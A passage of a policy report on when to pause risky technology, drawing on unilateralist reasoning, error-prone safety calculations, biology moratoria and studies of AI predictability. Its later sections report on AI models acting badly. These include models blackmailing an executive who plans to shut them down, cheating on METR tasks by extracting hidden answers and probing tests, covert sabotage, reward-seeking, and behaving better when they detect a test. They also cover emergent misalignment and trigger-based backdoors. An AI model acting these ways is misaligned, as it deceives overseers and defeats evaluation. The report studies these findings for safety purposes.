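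Even without competition, a group of well-meaning people can act too readily, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person is especially likely to be wrong. Suppose five laboratories each consider publishing the weights of a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With 20 laboratories, it rises to 64 per cent.

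These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to err together, and the chance that at least one was wrong would be closer to 5 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of the others agree. Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of the five laboratories had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful step to be dangerous, the chance that at least one would block it would be 23 per cent.

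Laboratories that want to avoid both problems should be careful about what they share, because evidence that a model is dangerous helps other laboratories avoid a mistake, but news about who is ahead may make them hurry.

### How far to trust a safety calculation

A developer might answer all this by calculating that its system is extremely safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

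P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The second half of the formula is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

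A 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw is a modest estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that leading journals give theirs, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, studies suggest that staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Both figures make it hard to believe that people assessing catastrophic risks make mistakes only once in a billion times, though neither measures that error rate.

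Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the argument puts a risk very low. *Probing the Improbable* notes that if an argument puts a risk at 10 per cent, a small chance of a flaw hardly changes the estimate. It makes a great difference for particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the probability of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident that an argument contains no mistake. The same reasoning lowers a forecast of near-certain doom, so it does not favour pessimists in particular.

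The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar problem. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They found that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, but they thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence thin.

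The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been willing to accept a risk of about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any real danger. If Compton did use that limit, and a flawed argument would have meant a 1 per cent chance of ignition, then by Ord's formula the physicists needed to be sure that the chance of a flaw was below about one in 3,000.

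They were right about the atmosphere. But human survival is weak evidence that the calculation was reliable, because nobody would be around to discuss it if it had been wrong.

American weapons designers did make a serious mistake nine years later. On 1 March 1954, they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands, expecting a yield of about 6 megatons, but it released 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the heavier one would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for the reaction. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

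Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in a theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the physics was sound, but the designers' model left out an important reaction, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught the error. A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second adds almost nothing.

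Economic models of AI have had errors too. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work to ask when a pause would be best. Houlden added a note in August 2025 saying that a coding error had affected those results. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some further cases.

In the 2024 version of Gans's paper, the formula for the highest acceptable chance of harm has a minus sign where its derivation requires a plus. With yearly benefits of 1, possible damage of 4 and second-year values cut by 10 per cent, the printed formula gives a limit of 61 per cent instead of the correct 39 per cent. Gans's broader conclusion still holds, because the limit would be only 25 per cent if people learned nothing from using the system.

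### The numbers nobody can measure

Some inputs to these models are reasonably reliable, such as counts of how many people die each year and estimates of what people pay to avoid danger. The most important inputs, including the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, are much less certain. Jones invented his figures for that chance, Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the result of a survey of experts, and Bostrom tried values from 1 to 99 per cent.

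Nobody can measure how fast safety research is reducing that chance either, because nobody can measure the chance itself. There is also no way to measure how likely a pause is to reveal the truth, how a rival would respond to one, or how dangerous a system would be if the argument for its safety were wrong. Experience with existing models can inform these estimates, but the most important ones concern systems that nobody has built.

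Other inputs are value judgements that no measurement could settle, such as how much future generations should count and whether a very long life is worth proportionally more than an ordinary one. Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent depends on both.

Price argues that when people can't avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options, they have no alternative to experts' rough and disputed probabilities. That is right, but they don't need to know the probabilities precisely. They can work out how high or low an unknown number would have to be to change the decision. In the invented example at the start, they have to decide only whether a year's research has more or less than a 16 per cent chance of revealing the truth. A developer who wants to build now should be prepared to explain why the chance is lower.

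## Limits set in dual-use biology

Biologists have probably argued more often than any other scientists about whether to do work they are able to do. Several times they or their governments have delayed such work, sometimes long enough to learn something. The table covers five such episodes.

| Episode | What scientists could do | What they did not understand | Limit | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
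| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria | Whether the altered bacteria could spread disease | Voluntary halt to some experiments | Containment matched to risk, relaxed from 1979 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–13 | Make the virus spread through the air between ferrets | Whether it would spread between people, and who might misuse the results | Voluntary moratorium, and a dispute over publication | Full publication, then a return to work |
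| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | How likely an accident was to start a pandemic | No new federal money | Review of each project |
| US funding ban, 2025–26 | Similar work on a wider range of organisms | Much the same | Suspension, then a ban on federal money | Still in force in late 2026 |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Not yet possible | Whether anything in nature would stop them | Scientists' call not to build them | Still in force, mostly without law |

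### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and nobody knew whether the bacteria could carry it into people. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. Two years later other Californian scientists found an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, which put such experiments within reach of many laboratories.

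In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried the group most. They admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under containment that matched its estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside one. The participants kept deferring a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any containment then available. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976.

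Scientists then tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and exposing mice to the bacteria. The mice stayed free of infection in almost every test. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial and international competition also drove the relaxation, so better understanding wasn't the only cause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and lightens the rules for low-risk research.

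This is the best case for the understanding view. The halt was short and addressed a specific question, and containment let scientists study the danger without exposing the public to it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regard the alarm as a mistake. But work done under the precautions helped show that the fears were exaggerated, and a delay can be justified even if the danger turns out to be small.

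Asilomar is a weaker model for deciding who should judge, because its organisers chose the participants and kept both biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of non-expert residents to examine them. The panel neither panicked nor simply deferred to the universities. After several months it recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards.

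### The dual-use dilemma

Asilomar dealt with accidents, but officials began to worry more about deliberate misuse of research in 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The same year, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had unexpectedly produced a deadlier mousepox virus.

A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven classes of experiment that other experts should review before they begin. These are experiments that would:

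- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen to escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn an organism or toxin into a weapon.

The committee did not want to ban these experiments. It relied mainly on universities' biosafety committees to review them, and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It classified the experiments by their results, so a scientist has to predict what an experiment will produce to know whether it needs review. The mousepox scientists might well have concluded in good faith that theirs did not.

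The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid analysed such a scientist's position in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007). A virologist in a dual-use dilemma has a reason to do the research, because it may save lives, and a reason not to, because it may give somebody else the means to kill. Her good intentions don't remove the conflict, since the harm would come through other people's choices. Miller and Selgelid thought the decision should be left neither to each scientist nor entirely to the government. They preferred something in between, such as an independent authority.

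Philosophers disagree about whether a virologist is responsible if a terrorist uses her results. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that society could not fairly hold scientists responsible for every use of their discoveries. Similarly, in law, one person's free and deliberate act can break the causal link between someone else's earlier conduct and the harm, a principle H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined in *Causation in the Law* (1959). But the philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2003 that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent, and that the value of knowledge is not great enough to exempt them.

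Douglas has the better argument. Most people would blame a pharmacist who left a cabinet of poisons unlocked if someone then used one to commit murder. The murderer deserves more of the blame, but blaming one person doesn't excuse the other. Bridgman's worry is still fair if the connection is remote, as it is for a mathematician whose theorem is used decades later in a missile. Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed in 2008 that a scientist's duty to prevent harm should depend partly on whether she can reasonably foresee the harm, whether she can prevent it, and whether it outweighs the benefits.

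If scientists were responsible only for the consequences they foresaw, they would have a reason not to look for others. Holding them responsible for negligence too removes that reason, because negligence covers what a careful person would have found out. The same standard can apply to AI developers. A company that knows it can't predict what its next model will be able to do can't use that failure as a defence.

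### The bird flu experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH money, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes health officials should look for. Nobody could tell whether the new versions would spread between people, and testing this on people would have been unethical.

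The dispute began after the experiments had ended. In December 2011 an American advisory board, created on the Fink committee's recommendation, asked Science and Nature to publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments, so that they could explain the benefits and governments could review their rules.

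A World Health Organization meeting that February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. In March the board reconsidered. It had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had feared, and nobody had found a workable way to share the details only with people who needed them. It unanimously approved Kawaoka's revised paper and approved Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda to produce that result. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

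The moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013 because they thought they had explained the work well enough and several governments had settled their rules. Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, they had not found that the danger was smaller than they had thought. The moratorium did give governments time to write rules, and in March 2012 the United States began to require its agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. But the timing was bad, because once the results existed, officials could only argue about who should read them.

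### The pause in American funding

Work of this kind is a type of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread between mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH later exempted 10.

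Officials used the time to ask how dangerous the work was. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that at his laboratory this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Both sides multiplied the chances of several steps, including a worker becoming infected and the infection spreading to others. Fouchier relied on the extra safeguards at his laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident records at other laboratories. Ord's argument about flawed calculations applies strongly to a figure as small as Fouchier's. It applies less to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure, but the records they used mostly concern different microbes.

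Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy hired by the government, produced a study of more than 1,000 pages. The firm found too little data on human error to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, so it assessed how much more dangerous altered viruses would be than natural ones. The absolute chance, which was the central number, therefore remained unknown after three years of deliberation.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would get an extra review. Reviewers had to decide whether the expected benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. By 2021 officials had sent only three projects to the review panel. Either few scientists wanted to do such work, or the officials who decided what to send read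 the rule narrowly.

### From review to a ban

The Covid-19 pandemic made this subject much more political, because some scientists and many politicians suspected that it had begun in a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would put more pathogens under review from 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to replace that policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In June NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

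The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of this research, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the outcomes appeared in the Fink report. He welcomes the ban, which he says covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The government is therefore withholding funding based on much the same list of worrying results that was previously used as a reason to review experiments.

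Scientists may still get funding for work that only might lead to one of these outcomes, but an independent board must first review their plans to make sure that the forbidden outcome doesn't occur. If it seems to be occurring, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they risk losing federal funding for up to five years.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier systems centred on a list of regulated pathogens, while the new one centres on the potential consequences of the research. Scientists can therefore no longer avoid review by working on an unlisted virus. But the new policy requires forecasting consequences, which is harder than checking a list. It counts an outcome as possible if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and honest experts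 may disagree about whether an outcome meets that standard.

The ban is also less absolute than the policy's opening statement that some research should not happen in any circumstance, because a footnote to the definition directs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harms. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

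Other scientists object to the ban itself. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness. His argument applies Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle. It is strongest against the broadest reading of the seven outcomes, because microbiologists routinely alter microbes to find out how they cause disease.

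The federal government can only withhold its own money. Institutions that take federal money must report risky work that others pay for, but officials acknowledge that they would need new legislation to stop it. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described such legislation as something for a working group to explore. The ban also does not cover research done purely on computers, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that officials chose to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than prohibit funding for it.

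Even the timetable is unclear, because one passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and another gives them until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until they have issued it and the review system exists.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. Nobody can make them yet, but some scientists had hoped to, out of curiosity and because such cells might produce long-lasting drugs.

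In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in Science in December 2024 alongside a technical report of about 300 pages, 38 scientists warned against building mirror bacteria. Two of them explain in Think Global Health that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of animal, and possibly in plants. The 38 scientists thought that somebody could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

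Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes a group of scientists who concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance". That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one, long before anyone can. Some of these scientists had shared a three-million-dollar government grant in 2019 to design and construct mirror cells. People who give up their own goal deserve more attention than people who object to somebody else's, though their sincerity doesn't make them right.

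The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe a mirror bacterium without making one. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the bacteria would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer nutrients. Scientists can still learn something without taking the risk of making the bacteria, by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

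In early 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar. The two signatories who wrote in Think Global Health believed that all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, but they were relying on what colleagues had told them. The 2026 American funding ban also covers creating mirror organisms.

Deciding where to set the limit is harder than agreeing that one is needed. The signatories want research on individual mirror molecules to continue because it could lead to treatments for infections and cancer. The same research supplies parts for a mirror cell, and nobody has settled which parts are too close to the finished organism. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the journalist Tom Ireland (2026) writes that preventing mirror life is proving more difficult than people might think.

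In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention must come before the first mirror organism is created, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They see little use in rules that adapt as evidence arrives, since there would be few reliable warning signs. They also expect that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. The report, from the RAND research institute, assumes the danger is real and doesn't test this independently. One of its authors, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the 2024 warning.

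A precedent from genetics supports doubts about voluntary restraint. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited human embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited.

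### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 2012, 39 signatures were enough to stop the bird flu experiments, because few laboratories in the world could do them. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so they could make a similar agreement, but it would have to be renewed with more and more people. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, which enlarges the group with a reason to acquire it. An agreement among today's leading companies could delay a capability by some years, but it could not prevent it permanently.

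Research funding gives governments much less control over AI than over biology. NIH could make scientists follow its guidelines because it paid for their work, and the limits of 2014 and 2026 also operate through grants. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so a government would need a law or some other kind of pressure, such as its own purchases of AI services. American biosecurity officials have not solved the same problem in privately funded biology.

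The comparison is most mixed on containment. A company can sell the use of a model while keeping the model on its own servers, whereas the journals in 2012 had no practical way to publish the useful part of a result and withhold the dangerous part. But a thief can copy a model's weights, and a capable AI system might search for flaws in its containment, which a virus can't do. In both fields, people may be able to remove built-in safeguards. The signatories in Think Global Health think that scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on nutrients found only in the laboratory, but that others could remove such safeguards fairly easily. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can likewise try to train its safeguards away.

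The biologists of 1974 could also test what they feared. They chose a virus that would clearly reveal a problem, and the reassuring result applied to a wide range of later experiments. A reassuring test of one AI model is a much less reliable guide to the next, more capable one.

Commercial pressure is the biggest difference between these cases and AI. Genentech, the company that first made human insulin in bacteria, was founded a year after Asilomar. In Nature in 2008, Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate a field it is too late. The flu researchers who stopped work in 2012 had no product to sell. Campaigners against mirror life deliberately exempt the mirror molecules that drug companies want. With AI, the models that cause concern are the products, and their sales help to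 pay for the next ones. Biologists' restraint is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would hold back at a comparable risk, since the biologists had much less to give up.

Mirror life is the closest parallel to superintelligence, because people are debating both before anyone can build them or depends on them. But a mirror cell that can feed itself and reproduce is clearly different from a mirror molecule, even if the steps between them are disputed. There is no such clear boundary between a better model and superintelligence, and each step towards superintelligence may be worth billions of dollars.

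### Missing cases

Altered bacteria have caused no epidemic, but nobody can know whether that would have been true without the 1975 Asilomar conference. The fears might have been mistaken, the precautions might have worked, or people might have been lucky. A long period without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a line of research carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of going 50 years without one. The losses from restraint are just as hard to see, because there is no record of a vaccine that nobody developed during a funding pause. Researchers could learn something about these losses by comparing the output of paused laboratories with that of similar ones that carried on, but they would learn almost nothing about rare catastrophes.

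The famous cases are also a selected sample, because they became famous when scientists argued in public, mostly in the United States. Laboratories that quietly dropped or pursued dangerous ideas are missing from the list. An international treaty banning biological weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union, which had helped to launch the treaty, was already building a large secret weapons programme that used the new genetic methods.

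## Experiments on how well developers predict and understand their models

The case for waiting depends on the claim that developers can build more capable models than they can predict, explain or control. Researchers can test this by comparing what people expected a model to do with what it did, and by checking whether the tools for inspecting and restraining models improve as fast as the models do.

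### Steady averages and missed forecasts

Average progress is fairly predictable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It is easy to extend that trend by a year, but, as with OpenAI's perplexity figures, someone who forecasts the score correctly would still know little about which new abilities the next model will have.

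Forecasts for individual tests have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey of forecasts with the results. The median forecast was about right for tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close for tests of using a computer and repairing software. It was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking. One likely reason is that some forecasters focused on the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. This miss is especially worrying because hacking is one of the abilities developers most need to foresee.

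A panel of experts was less accurate in forecasting AI progress on hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

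The test's problems change over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that models may score lower on later sets. According to a reader's comment under the post, this set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solved 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the experts were wrong by only about three problems. In an earlier study, the institute also found that experts had underestimated progress on three other tests, so this was probably not an isolated mistake.

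These forecasters expected the ability and misjudged when it would arrive. Developers have more trouble with behaviour that nobody thought to forecast.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a narrow set of 6,000 requests for help with code. Each request was followed by code with a security flaw and no comment or warning.

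The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Its answers on other subjects also changed. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring someone to kill him, and in other answers it claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate after the same training was about 50 per cent.

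The researchers also trained three comparison models to find out what had caused the change. One was trained on secure code, another on the same insecure code but with users asking for the security flaws, for example to teach a class, and a third on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of them became misaligned in a similar way. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code itself, since giving someone insecure code is bad behavior when done secretly but not when they need it for a class.

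They report that the result surprised even researchers in the field. Testing weaker models first would not have prepared a developer for it, because the effect was nearly absent in those models. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model thoroughly and find no misbehavior.

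These findings have limits. Another AI model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the training data in this and later studies was at least partly artificial. A separate group found that at least 75 per cent of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, so a few bad examples are less likely to cause it by accident.

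Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Some have traced it to patterns of activity inside the models, including one they call a "toxic persona", and reduced it by suppressing such patterns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

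Within about 16 months, researchers went from being surprised by the effect to partly predicting it, which is fast by the standards of most sciences. But they began only after someone had come across the effect, and a method for predicting it may not help predict the next surprise.

### Reading a model's internal activity

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for ideas that a model is using but has not written down.

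A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which changes a long list of numbers representing what the model has worked out so far. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in those numbers at one layer would affect the numbers at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. They averaged the effect over 1,000 passages of text and over the current and later positions in each passage:

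*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Here *h*(layer) is the numbers at the chosen layer and *h*(final) is those at the last one. Multiplying a layer's numbers by *J* and converting the result into words as the model normally does gives a list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it goes on to produce them. Because *J* is an average over many passages, it picks out ideas the model could put into words in general and filters out effects peculiar to one passage. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens.

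Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. The lens reveals the word "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. This is much better evidence than finding the word alone, because it shows that the model uses the pattern to reach its answer.

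The researchers then examined models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. They gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model trained in a way that led it to cheat and write sabotaged code. At the start of the model's replies, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while it showed essentially none in a normal model. In a second model, trained to flatter the biases of an automated grader and hide that aim, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the model was only asked to multiply 17 by 23. An older method of reading the same layers found neither word.

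Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic invited the commentary, but replication on another developer's model still makes it less likely that the results are specific to Anthropic's models.

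The lens leaves most of the model unexplained. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could still write fluently and recall facts, but it lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps. The lens finds only ideas that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know what determines which ideas enter the part of the model's activity that the lens reads.

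In the tests on misbehaving models, the researchers already knew what was wrong, so they could choose suspicious words to count. They also had a normal model for comparison. A developer inspecting a new frontier model has neither advantage, and would need to know how often the same words appear in normal models.

In an earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which a model reached its answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute for tracing those steps, since Dehaene and colleagues cite the same team's finding that a model's description of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the answer.

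### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In a test designed by Anthropic, a model working as an email assistant discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, which looked like an improvement in alignment.

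When Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Sonnet 4.5, they found "fake" and "fictional" in its internal activity before it had written anything. When they suppressed the patterns connected with being tested and reran the scenario, the model now sometimes threatened blackmail. The experiment shows that good behaviour in this test was weaker evidence than it had seemed. It doesn't show how often an unaltered Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail anyone in a real office, because suppressing these patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways.

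Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI found a similar problem in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of misconduct fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested, and when the researchers removed these remarks, it misbehaved more. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

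Developers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them, but a more capable model may notice subtler clues. Researchers can also use interpretability to look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, even if it doesn't say so, and see how it behaves when they suppress those signs.

### Three scores for one model

Measuring what a model can do has also become harder, though it should be easier than explaining it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks that take skilled people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then calculates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours.

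METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
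|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what users would get from the model. But this rule may underestimate what the model could do, because finding a loophole takes some ability, possibly more than the task required. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

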